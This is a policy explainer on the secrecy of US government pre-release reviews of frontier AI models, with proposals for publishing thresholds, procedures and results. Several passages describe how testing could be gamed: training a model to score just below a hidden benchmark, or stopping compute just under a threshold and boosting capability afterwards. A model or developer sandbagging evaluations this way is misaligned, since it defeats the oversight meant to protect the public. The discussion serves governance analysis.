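The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. There are clear reasons to hide the benchmark, since publishing it could show foreign hackers which attacks American agencies worry about and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons hardly apply to the procedure, such as how a developer requests a review and what happens if the testers run out of time.

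More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the briefings, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that such firms won't volunteer for a process they know so little about. Their models might then reach the public without a government test, which would undermine the policy's aim of improving security. However, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions a variety of smaller companies at the August briefing, so officials had not excluded all of them.

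Other critics worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which a president gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But secrecy makes it hard for even honest officials to prove that they chose fairly.

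In August, five Democratic senators argued that customers who fear sudden restrictions by a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If customers switch, American testers will have less influence over the models people use.

### What AISI publishes

AISI has been more open about results. For Mythos Preview, it published the number of attempts, the average number of steps completed and the limit on computing. These figures help an official judge how dangerous the model is without revealing how to carry out the attack. AISI also described its own incident in July within a week of discovering it.

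AISI also didn't give the dates of its Mythos tests, and ministers decline to list every model it examines. The public therefore learns quite a lot about some models but may not know that AISI has tested others.

CAISI could not copy all of this. AISI's published cyber tests used invented company networks, while American agencies have tested Mythos on real classified systems. A detailed account of the American tests could help someone attack those systems. But much of CAISI's work doesn't involve classified systems, and CAISI published a comparison of American and Chinese models before the halt.

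### De Mooy's five questions

In her August 2026 essay *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the review process.

| Question | What the US government had published by December 2026 | What De Mooy proposes |
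|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Its cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold | Publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the procedure |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no known rule on extensions | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a legal power |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners", with no criteria | Publish the criteria |
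| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No known right of appeal | Give written reasons, a way to end the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything | Release yearly statistics, and announce any restriction promptly with the reason |

The fourth question matters most in an urgent case. De Mooy argues that a developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand, so officials should explain their evidence and black out only what national security requires. The yearly statistics she wants would be cheap to produce and hard for an attacker to exploit, but they would come too late to help with any particular case.

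### Which compromises would work?

De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades the US government published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could announce that a model needs review if it can take over a small company network unaided, while the NSA keeps the test network secret.

Developers would also like to know before training whether a model will need review. They can calculate the computing power in advance, and earlier US proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy recommends such a number only as a first screen, because computing power is a poor measure of danger. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and then make the model much more capable with further training that uses little computing power. Public thresholds also help little when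 a report, like Amazon's, concerns a model already on sale. In such cases, officials would need to publish the evidence that justifies a restriction and the conditions for lifting it.

Short public summaries would help more in an emergency, provided they include numbers and the testers' confidence. In an invented summary of the Fable 5 case, the testers might report that Fable 5 wrote a working exploit in seven of 20 attempts and Opus 4.8 in six. They might add that they were confident the technique worked but had not tried harder targets. The only public account of CAISI's verdict on the Fable 5 safeguards is Anthropic's, which has none of these details.

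A summary can still mislead if officials choose what goes into it. Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would let members of Congress who can see the annex compare the two.

Outside reviewers with security clearances can check material that is kept from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already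 have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal would make errors easier to catch, but the reviewers would not be fully independent. They would work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to embarrass the department. The centres it names are also best known for computing and defence work, so a case about a biological virus would need other reviewers. The review need not delay an urgent assessment if one reviewer joins the team at the start.

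The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because officials could publish the criteria without naming any customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) separately proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own outside evaluators. The body would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but would not by itself give evaluators access to classified findings.

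Testers can publish the details after the developer fixes the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This suits a narrow jailbreak, because outsiders can then check both the original claim and the fix. Before publishing, the testers should try the jailbreak on other companies' models, since one developer's fix doesn't protect those.

Some of the problems testers find can never be fixed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a recipe for a virus stays dangerous after a developer stops its model from providing it. Testers can still publish the success rate and withhold the recipe. Officials should set a date, perhaps 90 days after the assessment, by which they either publish what they can or explain to Congress in writing why they haven't.
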